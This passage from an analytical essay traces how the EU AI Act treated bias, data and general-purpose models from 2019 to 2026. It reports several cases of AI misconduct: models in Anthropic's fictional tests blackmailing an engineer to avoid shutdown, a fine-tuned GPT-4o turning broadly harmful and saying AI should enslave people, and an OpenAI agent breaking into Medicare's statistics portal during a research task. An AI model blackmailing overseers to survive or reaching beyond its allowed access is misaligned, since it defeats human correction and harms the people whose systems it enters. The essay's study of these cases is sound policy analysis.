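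The priority the Commission gave to data is clearest in the fines it proposed in 2021, which were higher for breaking the data rules than for failing to provide for human oversight. The highest fine, up to €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, was reserved for using a forbidden system or breaching Article 10, which covered data. The maximum for failing to provide for human oversight was €20 million or 4%. In the final text, only forbidden uses carry the highest fine, and breaches of the data and oversight requirements both carry fines of up to €15 million or 3%.

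### The duties beside it

Article 14 of the proposal, on human oversight, derives from both the GDPR's right to human intervention and the expert group's requirement on autonomy. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, resist automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too much), disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". For remote biometric identification, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

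The final text requires oversight to be proportionate to the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Its definition of AI also mentions autonomy, unlike the one in the 2021 proposal. In 2019 the expert group had reworded the idea that more autonomy calls for more control, and the final text thus brought it back as binding law.

Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Systems must withstand errors, faults, and attacks by people who tamper with the training data or craft inputs to fool the model. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must address the risk that biased outputs become future training data. Legislators softened this article too, changing "resilient" to "as resilient as possible", which suggests that they were making strict requirements workable in general rather than weakening the data requirements in particular.

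Most of these duties had not yet taken effect when the EU delayed them in 2026, so nobody can say how well they work.

### Who decides what counts as bias

Balayn and Gürses published their study soon after the proposal. It includes a table of how five policy documents explained AI's discriminatory effects. All five named data as a cause, and three also named algorithms and how people design and develop systems. Those three were the White Paper, the AI Act proposal, and a text from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU.

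The count shows how common the data explanation was, but the sample is small and not neutral. One of the two documents that named only data was a paper on data quality by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, whose subject left little room for other causes. The other was the Commission's action plan against racism. The agency's paper also counted the choice of target variable ("validity of target label") as a matter of data, and a definition that wide makes many more problems look like data problems.

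Balayn and Gürses also wrote that all the documents call for less biased datasets, but in their own table of remedies, only two of the five documents clearly call for better training data. In two more, they found it unclear what the debiasing should apply to. In the last, they found no explicit mention of debiasing data, although they quote it elsewhere as saying that training data must be accurate and that potential biases "have to be addressed". Their evidence supports the claim that European policy favoured debiasing data, but not that policymakers had considered nothing else.

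Their main objection is that debiasing risks "shifting political problems into the domain of design dominated by commercial actors". Suppose a company finds that its hiring software rejects more qualified women than qualified men. It can equalise the rate at which qualified women and men are rejected, interview the same share of each group, or decide that the gap is small enough to leave. Each choice favours different people, and the company can make it privately, whereas a legislature or a court would normally have to defend it in public.

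Article 10 is open to this objection. It lets the provider decide which groups to examine and how much inequality is acceptable. For most high-risk uses, the provider rather than an outside inspector also checks compliance. Industry-led standards bodies write the detailed technical rules, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law.

The oversight duties only partly meet the objection. They move some power away from the provider, because a recruiter or doctor who doesn't work for the provider can reject a result. But the provider still designs the screen and controls that person uses. A supervisor also sees one case at a time, while this kind of discrimination shows up only across hundreds of cases. That may be one reason the American hospital's doctors corrected so little of the disparity. Human oversight works better when a recommendation is wildly wrong or a system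 needs to be stopped at once.

Three additions to the final text come closer to what the study called for. Public bodies and some private ones, including banks that score borrowers, must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. People can complain to a regulator, and those subject to certain high-risk decisions can demand an explanation of the system's role. The 2021 proposal gave the people affected by AI no such rights. The bans also partly answer the study, because the legislature made the political choice itself instead of relying on companies to debias their systems.

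The study's last objection was that policymakers "treat AI systems like a packaged product", finished on the day of sale and built for one purpose. A company may take somebody else's model, train it further on its own examples and put it to a new use. Checks on the original dataset will miss whatever goes wrong afterwards. Article 10 requires data to suit the intended purpose of a high-risk system, but the 2021 proposal did not mention general-purpose models, which are not built for any one purpose.

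## Large language models, 2019 to 2021: what scrutiny of data showed and missed

General-purpose models already existed when the Commission published its proposal in April 2021. The best known were language models, which learn to predict the next word in a text and can then write text themselves. The research company OpenAI had announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020.

### GPT-2 and its staged release

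OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word, but it could also answer simple questions, summarise articles and translate crudely, because the pages happened to contain examples of people doing these things.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts and spam. The announcement also mentioned biased language, but its specific examples all concerned deliberate misuse. OpenAI asked governments to measure the progress of AI capabilities more systematically.

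Over the next nine months, OpenAI released versions with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and finally 1.5 billion parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported that the company's staff watched online forums during this period and found people discussing misuse, but very few with explicit plans. It warned that governments and skilled criminals would be harder to observe. Students at two universities replicated GPT-2, and one group published its copy, so withholding the model could only delay access to it. The delay may have prevented some misuse, or there may have been little to prevent.

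OpenAI also tested GPT-2 for bias. The model associated "criminal" with men and "God" with Christianity. Between the two largest versions, the tests for gender, racial and religious bias showed no statistically significant change, although larger versions generally wrote more coherent text. A regulator who looked only at those results would not have noticed the improvement. (It was probably a modest one, since researchers at Cornell found diminishing returns from size in how well the text fooled readers.)

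### How Congress responded

Congress considered GPT-2 as part of the problem of fake media. On 13 June 2019 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, audio and video made with AI. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, described GPT-2 at the hearing and admitted that the company did not know how to gather systematic evidence about the threat. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019) recommended a team inside government to measure AI progress in areas that matter to national security.

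Thirteen days later Clark testified again, alongside Joy Buolamwini, to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The transcript, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), shows how prominent data had become. The chairwoman, Eddie Bernice Johnson, opened with examples of discrimination and spoke of algorithms trained on biased data. Jim Baird, a Republican, said that how companies and governments collect and use data was "at the heart of the ethical and policy debate". Clark said that AI systems usually go wrong because people give them the wrong objectives or the wrong training data.

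Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, asked what he called "the Skynet question", about a future in which AI runs much of people's lives. Clark answered that people would eventually give AI systems more autonomy, and that governments should first build institutions to measure those systems. When Beyer asked about machine consciousness, Buolamwini replied that this worry "sometimes misses the real-world issues of dumb AI", and cited software that missed children in the road more often than it missed adults.

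That reply is unusually direct evidence that concern about bias could draw attention away from more advanced systems. But Beyer still asked the witnesses to think about the long term as well, and another Democrat, Brad Sherman, said that cars hitting children was no reason to dismiss the question. Buolamwini had told the committee earlier that technical fixes could not remedy the racial bias of criminal risk scores, so she was not offering better data as a cure.

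Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed human extinction at length. They listed four possible reasons for this neglect, including the subject's origins in science fiction and computer scientists' habit of not writing about the harms of their work. They did not list competition from research on fairness, but they noted that work relevant to extinction usually helps with smaller problems too, so researchers tend to explain it in terms of those problems. They also thought that unfairness in AI systems could become a matter of survival if the systems grew powerful enough.

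On 20 December 2019 President Trump signed a defence bill containing what WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019) called the first federal law on deepfakes. One provision, listed in the US Code as *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications* (2019), required the director of national intelligence to report on foreign governments' use of faked media and "machine-generated text", and to warn Congress of foreign attempts to use either against American elections. A year later Congress's *IOGAN Act* (2020) directed the National Science Foundation to support research on deepfakes and similar outputs.

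The 2019 provision does not name GPT-2, but its reference to generated text suggests that the debate over such models had some influence. Neither provision placed duties on American developers. The intelligence report was to assess what China and Russia could do, a narrower task than the measurement of AI progress that OpenAI had requested. In this case, Congress chose what to look for out of concern about national security rather than bias.

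### GPT-3 learns from the prompt

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Before GPT-3, a company that wanted software for a new language task usually had to collect thousands of labelled examples and train a model on them. GPT-3 could often perform a new task after being given a few examples in the prompt, the text that a user types in, without any change to its parameters. This is called few-shot learning. For example, a user could list several English words with their French translations, add another English word, and get the French for it.

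Few-shot prompting, which defines a task through examples in the prompt, made it harder to apply rules like Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which tie data requirements to a system's purpose. OpenAI could not know every purpose in advance, and the examples might be five lines written by a customer.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, shows how much a model's ability can depend on its size. In one test, the full model solved every two-digit addition and about 80% of three-digit additions. A version with 13 billion parameters, trained on the same text, solved only about half of the two-digit additions and fewer than 10% of the three-digit ones. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model had not memorised most of the answers. Checking the dataset for errors and missing groups would not have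 revealed the difference in ability between the two versions.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, named misuse and bias as the two main concerns about the model. On misuse, it reported that people could tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones only about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On bias, it reported that for 83% of 388 occupations, GPT-3 was more likely to continue a sentence with a male word than a female one, and that it associated words such as "violent" with Islam more than with other religions.

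*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that developers had built most earlier models for a single task, so one measure was enough to evaluate them. GPT-3, however, had uses ranging from chatbots to writing computer code. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarised a workshop attended by OpenAI researchers. Researchers usually analyse bias in a particular use, so one participant thought it especially hard to reduce bias in a multipurpose model by changing the training data. The workshop's other suggestions included filtering the model's output, training it further on selected examples, and running more tests before release.

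Stanford researchers later tested one use of GPT-3, deciding whether to treat patients' pain. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the model was 3.6% more likely to refuse treatment if the patient was Black. Such a test measures what the trained model does and could be run on any model without access to its training data, but only for uses that somebody has thought of.

### Datasheets and model cards

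In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *Datasheets for Datasets*, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. A dataset's creators would answer standard questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and which uses they advise against. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, recommended the idea to the House science committee in 2019. To show why it mattered, she cited at least nine police departments that used predictive software while under investigation or oversight for biased or corrupt policing. A datasheet could warn a buyer that records from such departments were unreliable, even if every entry matched the police files.

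In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues published a companion proposal, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short document that describes a trained model's intended uses, limits and test results for different groups of people. Such a card would have exposed the gaps that Gender Shades found. OpenAI published one for GPT-2 with its findings on bias and advice on use.

A datasheet describes what went into a model, whereas a model card can describe anything its developer chooses to test. Researchers had developed this kind of testing and reporting to study discrimination, and companies later extended it to other dangers. OpenAI's "system card" for GPT-4 in 2023 reported tests of whether the model could help make weapons or acquire resources by itself.

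A developer that writes its own card can still leave out bad results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed that outsiders audit large models during a staged release, with a neutral board deciding who gets early access. If the company decided, auditors might fear losing access for publishing unflattering results.

### "Stochastic Parrots" and the dispute at Google

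The best-known critique of large language models appeared in March 2021. Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell (under a joke name, "Shmargaret Shmitchell") wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They made four main arguments:

- **Undocumented data:** Developers were collecting more text than they could describe, so nobody could examine it properly or trace a model's faults to it.
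- **Encoded bias:** A huge dataset need not be a diverse one. OpenAI had chosen GPT-2's web pages by following links that Reddit users liked, and about two thirds of American Reddit users were men.
- **Cost:** Training used a great deal of money and energy, and the people most exposed to climate change were the least likely to benefit.
- **Misleading fluency:** A language model joins words according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves and may trust text that nobody stands behind.

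By then Gebru no longer worked at Google. In late 2020 managers told her to withdraw the paper or take Google employees' names off it. She set out conditions for staying, and Google replied that it was accepting her resignation. Gebru said the company had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work on making models more efficient and less biased. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest, and several members of Congress wrote to Google asking for an explanation. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her email for evidence about Gebru's treatment. The company said Mitchell had moved confidential files out of the company.

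Large companies did not always welcome scrutiny of their data, at least when it came with doubts about whether they should keep building larger models.

Its warning about documentation proved correct. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it disclosed neither the model's size nor the contents of its training data. The warnings about bias and fluency also proved correct. That year, a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing nonexistent court decisions generated by ChatGPT.

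The argument about expense and carbon emissions is only partly right. Training became so expensive that few organisations could afford it. But the paper and Whittaker both used an estimate that training one model could emit as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. That estimate came from an automated search through many possible designs, and an ordinary training run of the time emitted far less.

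The image of the parrot has aged worst. It suggests a system that can only recombine phrases, and it gave readers little reason to expect models that would write working software or operate other computers. The harms the paper describes mostly happen when a person reads a text and is hurt or misled by it. Even its discussion of extremists, who might fill message boards with generated posts, is about the effect on readers.

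### What a model does with tools

A language model becomes an agent when its developer lets it use tools, such as a browser, an email account or a program that runs code. The model still produces text, but another program carries out some of that text as commands. Giving a model an email account does not alter its original training data, so a review of those data would not show the change.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found that safety training for conversation did not reliably carry over to other settings. It tested several companies' models in fictional situations. In one, a model learned that engineers planned to shut it down, and it could blackmail one of them to prevent this. Some models, including Claude 4, blackmailed the engineer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes Claude's behavior largely to a gap in its safety training,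 which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools.

A defender of the data framing could, with some justification, call this a failure of representativeness. Article 10 requires providers to look for gaps in their data, and a careful search might have found this one. But the data lacked a kind of situation rather than a group of people, and adding that situation helped only a little. When the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model faced similar temptations and did not give in, misbehaviour on their tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the model also explained its ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

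The most efficient dataset was quite unlike the tests: a user faced an ethical dilemma, and Claude only gave advice. Training on it reduced misbehaviour about as much as training on a set of tempting situations 28 times its size, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. The quality of the advice strongly affected the results. Misbehaviour was about 1% when Claude revised its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles, but 19% when the researchers skipped that step.

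These results come from one company testing its own models in invented scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss, and that they do not fully understand why some of the methods work.

An earlier experiment produced the opposite effect. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small dataset of 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, and it sometimes said that AI should enslave people.

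The same insecure code did not make a model broadly harmful when Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that users asked for it to teach a security class. Flawed data had clearly caused the harm in the original experiment, which seems to support the data framing, but an inspector who counted the errors in the code would have found the same number in both datasets. The datasets differed in what the examples implied about the assistant, which was deceiving its user in the first and helping with a lesson in the second.

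The model's earlier training matters too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that emergent misalignment is uneven across questions. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which answers would go wrong. A company that adapts someone else's model therefore cannot judge the result from its own dataset alone.

Data shape how a model behaves, and developers can use them to make it safer. Testing the trained models showed which dataset worked best for Claude and which code examples were harmful. Checking the data against the Commission's 2021 list of qualities (relevant, representative, free of errors and complete) would not have shown either.

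### An agent in a government portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reported that the agent accessed public and non-public data. The government made the breach public in September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised. It also reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had complained to OpenAI's chief executive about how slowly the company had disclosed the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that officials' messages showed delays inside the Australian government as well.

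If the portal had belonged to a European health agency and the Commission's 2021 proposal had been law, the proposal's data requirements would not have applied, because a general research assistant was not on the list of high-risk uses. They would not have helped much anyway, since an agent does not learn which files it may open from accurate and representative health statistics. The article on human oversight is more relevant, but a stop button works only if somebody is watching and realises that the agent has gone too far. The article on cybersecurity was meant to protect AI systems from attackers and did not cover an AI system that breaks into other systems.

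Older laws do not fit this case well. The GDPR would have applied if the files contained personal data. A 2013 EU directive makes it a crime to break into a computer system intentionally, but it is hard to say who intended this break-in if the user had only asked for research.

The most useful rule in the proposal might have been a little-noticed one that required providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them. This would have dealt with Albanese's complaint about late disclosure. But this rule, too, covered only high-risk systems, and reading some statistics files might not have counted as a serious incident.

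## How general-purpose models were added to the EU AI Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by use, so a regulator could not classify a model such as GPT-3 until somebody gave it a use. Boine and Rolnick (2023) point out in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* that the proposal relied heavily on a system's "intended purpose". Uuk (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the proposal did not work well for models whose risks nobody could understand from any single deployment. Article 10 was also difficult to apply to such models, because it is hard to say whom a model's training text should represent if the model will both answer patients' questions and write computer code.

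### Warnings in the 2021 consultation

The Commission invited comments on its proposal in the summer of 2021. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, responded on 4 August with its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021). As an example of an existing harm, the institute cited GPT-3 completing sentences about Muslims with references to shootings and bombs. It asked for risk assessments to cover all of a system's intended uses instead of one.

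In *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (2021), Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues at Cambridge and Valencia considered what would happen if a company adapted a general language model for use in a court or hospital. The proposal did not make clear whether that company or the model's original developer had to meet the requirements. They warned that this could create loopholes and urged the Commission to address the question before such systems came to dominate the market.

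Clarke and his colleagues, who described themselves as researchers on AI's long-term effects on society, wanted the robustness rules to mention alignment, meaning that a system pursues what people intend. But they also warned that a company whose AI health adviser was less accurate for one group might lobby for a fairness measure that hid the problem. Ryan and Shrishak's letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, *A serious loophole in Europe's draft AI Regulation?*, similarly cited research on GPT-3's potential to radicalise people alongside its developers' findings on gender and race.

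Findings of bias helped people argue for regulating general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) based its case for regulating them on bias, extremist content and leaked personal data. This choice of examples may have been partly tactical, since Critch and Krueger had noticed that researchers tend to explain work on extreme risks in terms of smaller problems.

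### Two readings of Article 52a

The Council of the EU represents the member states' governments, which take turns holding its presidency for six months and drafting its compromises. Slovenia, which held the presidency in late 2021, added an Article 52a on general-purpose AI in its draft of 29 November, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021). According to the accompanying summary, selling or using such a system "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the law. Anyone who gave the system a high-risk purpose would count as its provider and take on the provider's duties.

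The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021) gave the reason, which was that the developer of a general-purpose system may have little or no influence over whether a product built on it complies. That is true of human oversight, since OpenAI cannot supervise every recruiter. It is much less true of training data. A small company that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 would have had to answer for text that only OpenAI could inspect. (The same report recorded complaints that the requirement for error-free and complete data was almost impossible to meet, which helps to explain why legislators later softened Article 10.)

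Most observers at the time read Article 52a as an exemption. Open Future, a European think tank, titled its 2021 summary *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Brussels Privacy Hub read the article the same way in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*. In 2026, Uuk instead called the Slovenian text "the earliest hint that the use-case structure had a gap".

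Uuk, who worked on these provisions for the Future of Life Institute, was more critical while the article was still under discussion. Shrishak and Uuk (2022), in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof*, complained that it "still fails to address the harms arising from these systems". The two readings are compatible, because one describes the article's legal effect and the other its place in the negotiations. The article would have created an exemption, but it also made general-purpose AI a separate category. The next presidency kept the category and reversed the exemption.

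### The French and Czech versions

France published its replacement on 13 May 2022. Under the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), a general-purpose system that people might use for a high-risk purpose had to meet most of the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 10. The developer would check its own compliance. Where those requirements referred to a system's intended purpose, the developer had to read this as meaning its "possible use" as a high-risk system.

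France's version made the company that held the data responsible for its suitability, but this duty was almost unlimited. The developer of a language model would have needed data suited to hiring, credit scoring, policing and every other high-risk use the model might serve. France extended the rules on data to general-purpose systems but left out the article on human oversight, which requires that people be able to stop a system.

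Developers could also avoid the duties just by stating in the instructions that all high-risk uses were excluded, provided they did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A developer that learned of statistically significant misuse would have to act against it. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt.

Industry objected to the whole approach. Before the Council's vote in December 2022, the employers' federation BusinessEurope wrote that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". On that logic, the law regulates uses because uses create the risk, so a model that mostly drafts emails should not face the same duties as a tool that rejects job applicants. This argument assumes that whoever chooses the use can also control the risk, but a customer cannot correct a fault that arose when someone else trained the model.

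Ten civil society groups made that case in an October letter, which Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reproduces in part. They asked legislators to divide responsibility according to each company's control, resources and capabilities, and pointed out that only a handful of very well-resourced companies developed these systems.

The Czech presidency reached a compromise by postponing the decision on how to regulate general-purpose systems. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under that position, some high-risk requirements would apply to these systems, but only after the Commission had held a consultation, assessed the impact and adopted a further act specifying how they would apply (*Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act*, 2022). This left developers without a definite duty, but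 it also avoided applying rules designed for hiring software to language models before checking whether those rules were suitable.

### From ChatGPT to the December 2023 agreement

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 and that its popularity surprised legislators. Uuk writes that ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore". The 2021 warnings and the French draft support Uuk's claim that the problem was already known, since the Council had debated general-purpose AI for a year before ChatGPT existed.

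The European Parliament adopted its version in June 2023. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) compares it with the Commission's and the Council's. Parliament wrote duties for "foundation models" directly into the law and applied them before anyone built the model into a product. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, test their models with independent experts, and use only datasets that they had examined for suitability and possible bias. Gstrein and his colleagues report that one aim was to catch problems such as language bias early, whatever the model's eventual use. This was the closest any version came to a workable Article 10 for general models, because developers would have to look for bias but their data would not have to suit every purpose.

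The three institutions then had to agree on one text. In July the Future of Life Institute (2023) asked negotiators to include systems that can act and plan as well as those that generate content. Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models* reported that, days before the final talks, three of the largest member states, France, Germany and Italy, did not support the presidency's approach.

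Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), a draft from ten days earlier, shows how much was still open:

- **Evaluation:** The draft required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The final law requires this only for models with systemic risk.
- **Size:** The draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The final threshold is 10^25, which covers more models.
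- **Rights:** The draft's definition of systemic risk named national security, public policy and public health. The final definition also includes fundamental rights.

Parliament approved the law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The final duties for a general-purpose model depend on its risk and whether its developer releases it under a free and open-source licence.

| Duty | Most models | Open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open or closed |
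|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy on copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | No | No | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
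| Protect the model from theft and attack | No | No | Yes |

The last four duties concern the model's own behaviour and security, however a customer uses it. They would have covered the model behind an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal, if that model was large enough.

### The line at 10^25 operations

The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or ten trillion trillion. There is a simple way to estimate the number. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which makes six operations for each parameter and token:

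operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23, which is about a thirtieth of the threshold. A model of the same size would reach the threshold after training on about 9.5 trillion tokens.

The Commission's guidelines suggest 10^23 operations as a rough minimum for a general-purpose model, so GPT-3 would count as one, but it would be presumed exempt from the extra duties. The Future of Life Institute had cited sentences GPT-3 had written about Muslims to argue for regulating such models, but the final law would not have required OpenAI to test for that kind of output.

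A developer can calculate this number before training begins, but nobody can fully measure a model's abilities until it exists. The number is also a fair guide to ability among models of the same generation, as GPT-3's results in arithmetic suggested, but it becomes less reliable as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. The law therefore lets the Commission change the threshold or designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, and it lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model is harmless. The criteria for designation include a model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, so the law did eventually address the concern about systems that act.

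The formula also shows how far this part of the law had moved from treating AI risk as a data problem. The result depends on the number of training tokens but not on their content, so a model trained on ten trillion carefully balanced tokens has the same legal status as one trained on ten trillion tokens of abusive text.

### What remained of the data rules

Negotiators dropped Parliament's proposal that developers of general-purpose models be required to examine their datasets for bias. They kept a requirement to publish a summary of training content, but this came from a dispute over copyright. Parliament had wanted developers to summarise the copyrighted material they used. The final law widened this to all training content. According to its recitals, the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to enforce their rights.

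Developers must list their main datasets and the websites that supplied the most text in the Commission's template. A reader could learn from this list that a model relied heavily on a few English-language sites, much as Bender, Gebru and their co-authors worked out that GPT-2's training text reflected the tastes of Reddit users. The summary partly addresses their complaint about undocumented data. But a developer meets this duty by publishing the summary, and need not change the dataset even if the summary shows that it is lopsided.

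The technical documentation, which developers give to regulators on request, must also describe how they selected their data and any methods they used to detect bias. Negotiators appear to have borrowed from fairness research. A footnote to the documentation duty in the November 2023 draft reads: "Add a recital referring to the possibility to use model cards." Mitchell and Gebru had designed model cards to expose unequal error rates, but legislators defined the main risks of general-purpose models quite differently.

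### Discrimination in the Code of Practice

The law left the details to a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly a thousand participants. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) compares its four versions.

The first draft, which the Commission announced in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. According to Torchio and Goodger, the second draft divided risks into two tiers, and critics objected that this made serious concerns such as large-scale discrimination optional. The third draft renamed the lower tier "other types of risks for potential consideration", which drew more criticism.

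The final code, published on 10 July 2025, dropped the two tiers. It names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Torchio and Goodger welcome the end of the tiers but want the next revision to list discrimination. In practice, a company must still assess whether its model could help make a weapon, but can first decide whether discrimination by its model is a systemic risk at all.

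There is a reasonable argument for leaving discrimination off the list. The law defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and Amazon's hiring tool showed that a model can discriminate without advanced capabilities. The EU also has separate rules for hiring software. However, the law's recitals mention harmful bias and discrimination among the risks to consider, and a large model can spread an error more widely than a small one. If a thousand employers build hiring tools on the same model, all of them may reject an applicant whom the model underrates.

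Torchio and Goodger cite a campaign group's finding that industry had privileged access to the Commission, but they do not show that companies got discrimination removed. Whatever the reason, concern about advanced capabilities had pushed discrimination down the list, which was the opposite of what critics of the data framing had feared.

The code gives regulators more information than the 2021 proposal did, because it requires outside evaluation of most new systemic-risk models. But developers don't have to submit full reports until they release a model, when harm may be harder to prevent. The final version also leaves out an earlier protection for whistleblowers. More than twenty companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply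 with the Act.

### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a developer to reduce a risk, and take a model off the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. Companies that released models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Uuk, the office had more than 125 staff in July 2026 and a panel of 60 independent scientists to advise it.

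The rules on high-risk systems, the older part of the law, have fallen behind schedule. European standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical rules, and many member states were slow to set up regulators. Negotiators therefore agreed on an amending law on 6 May 2026, and member states' ambassadors confirmed the agreement a week later, according to the Council of the EU's *Letter sent to the European Parliament* (2026). Parliament adopted the amending law in June, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, it was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, less than a week before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

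Those duties, including Article 10, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the missing standards had appeared by then. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels had only given itself more time. Raposo objects that the high-risk rules demand too much, but a supporter of strong rules could equally object that people rejected by hiring software must wait another sixteen months for protection.

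*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also lets more companies use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems already had this permission, and the regulation extends it to companies that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that the newly included companies may use such data only when strictly necessary to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had asked in January for the permission to stay that narrow.

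The developer of a language model may therefore collect data on people's ethnic origin to check whether the model treats them unequally, but the amendment does not require this check. The permission took effect at once, while the delay postponed the duty to look for bias in high-risk systems. This helps companies that want to prepare early, but it also gives other companies a reason to hold sensitive data well before they must use it to look for bias.

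Since 2 December 2026, a new ban in the same law has prohibited companies from selling AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and any other system that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. A general-purpose image generator can therefore fall under the ban even if its provider never intended it to produce these images. The suggested safeguards begin with cleaning the data but also include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse by users.

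### Did the late start weaken the model rules?

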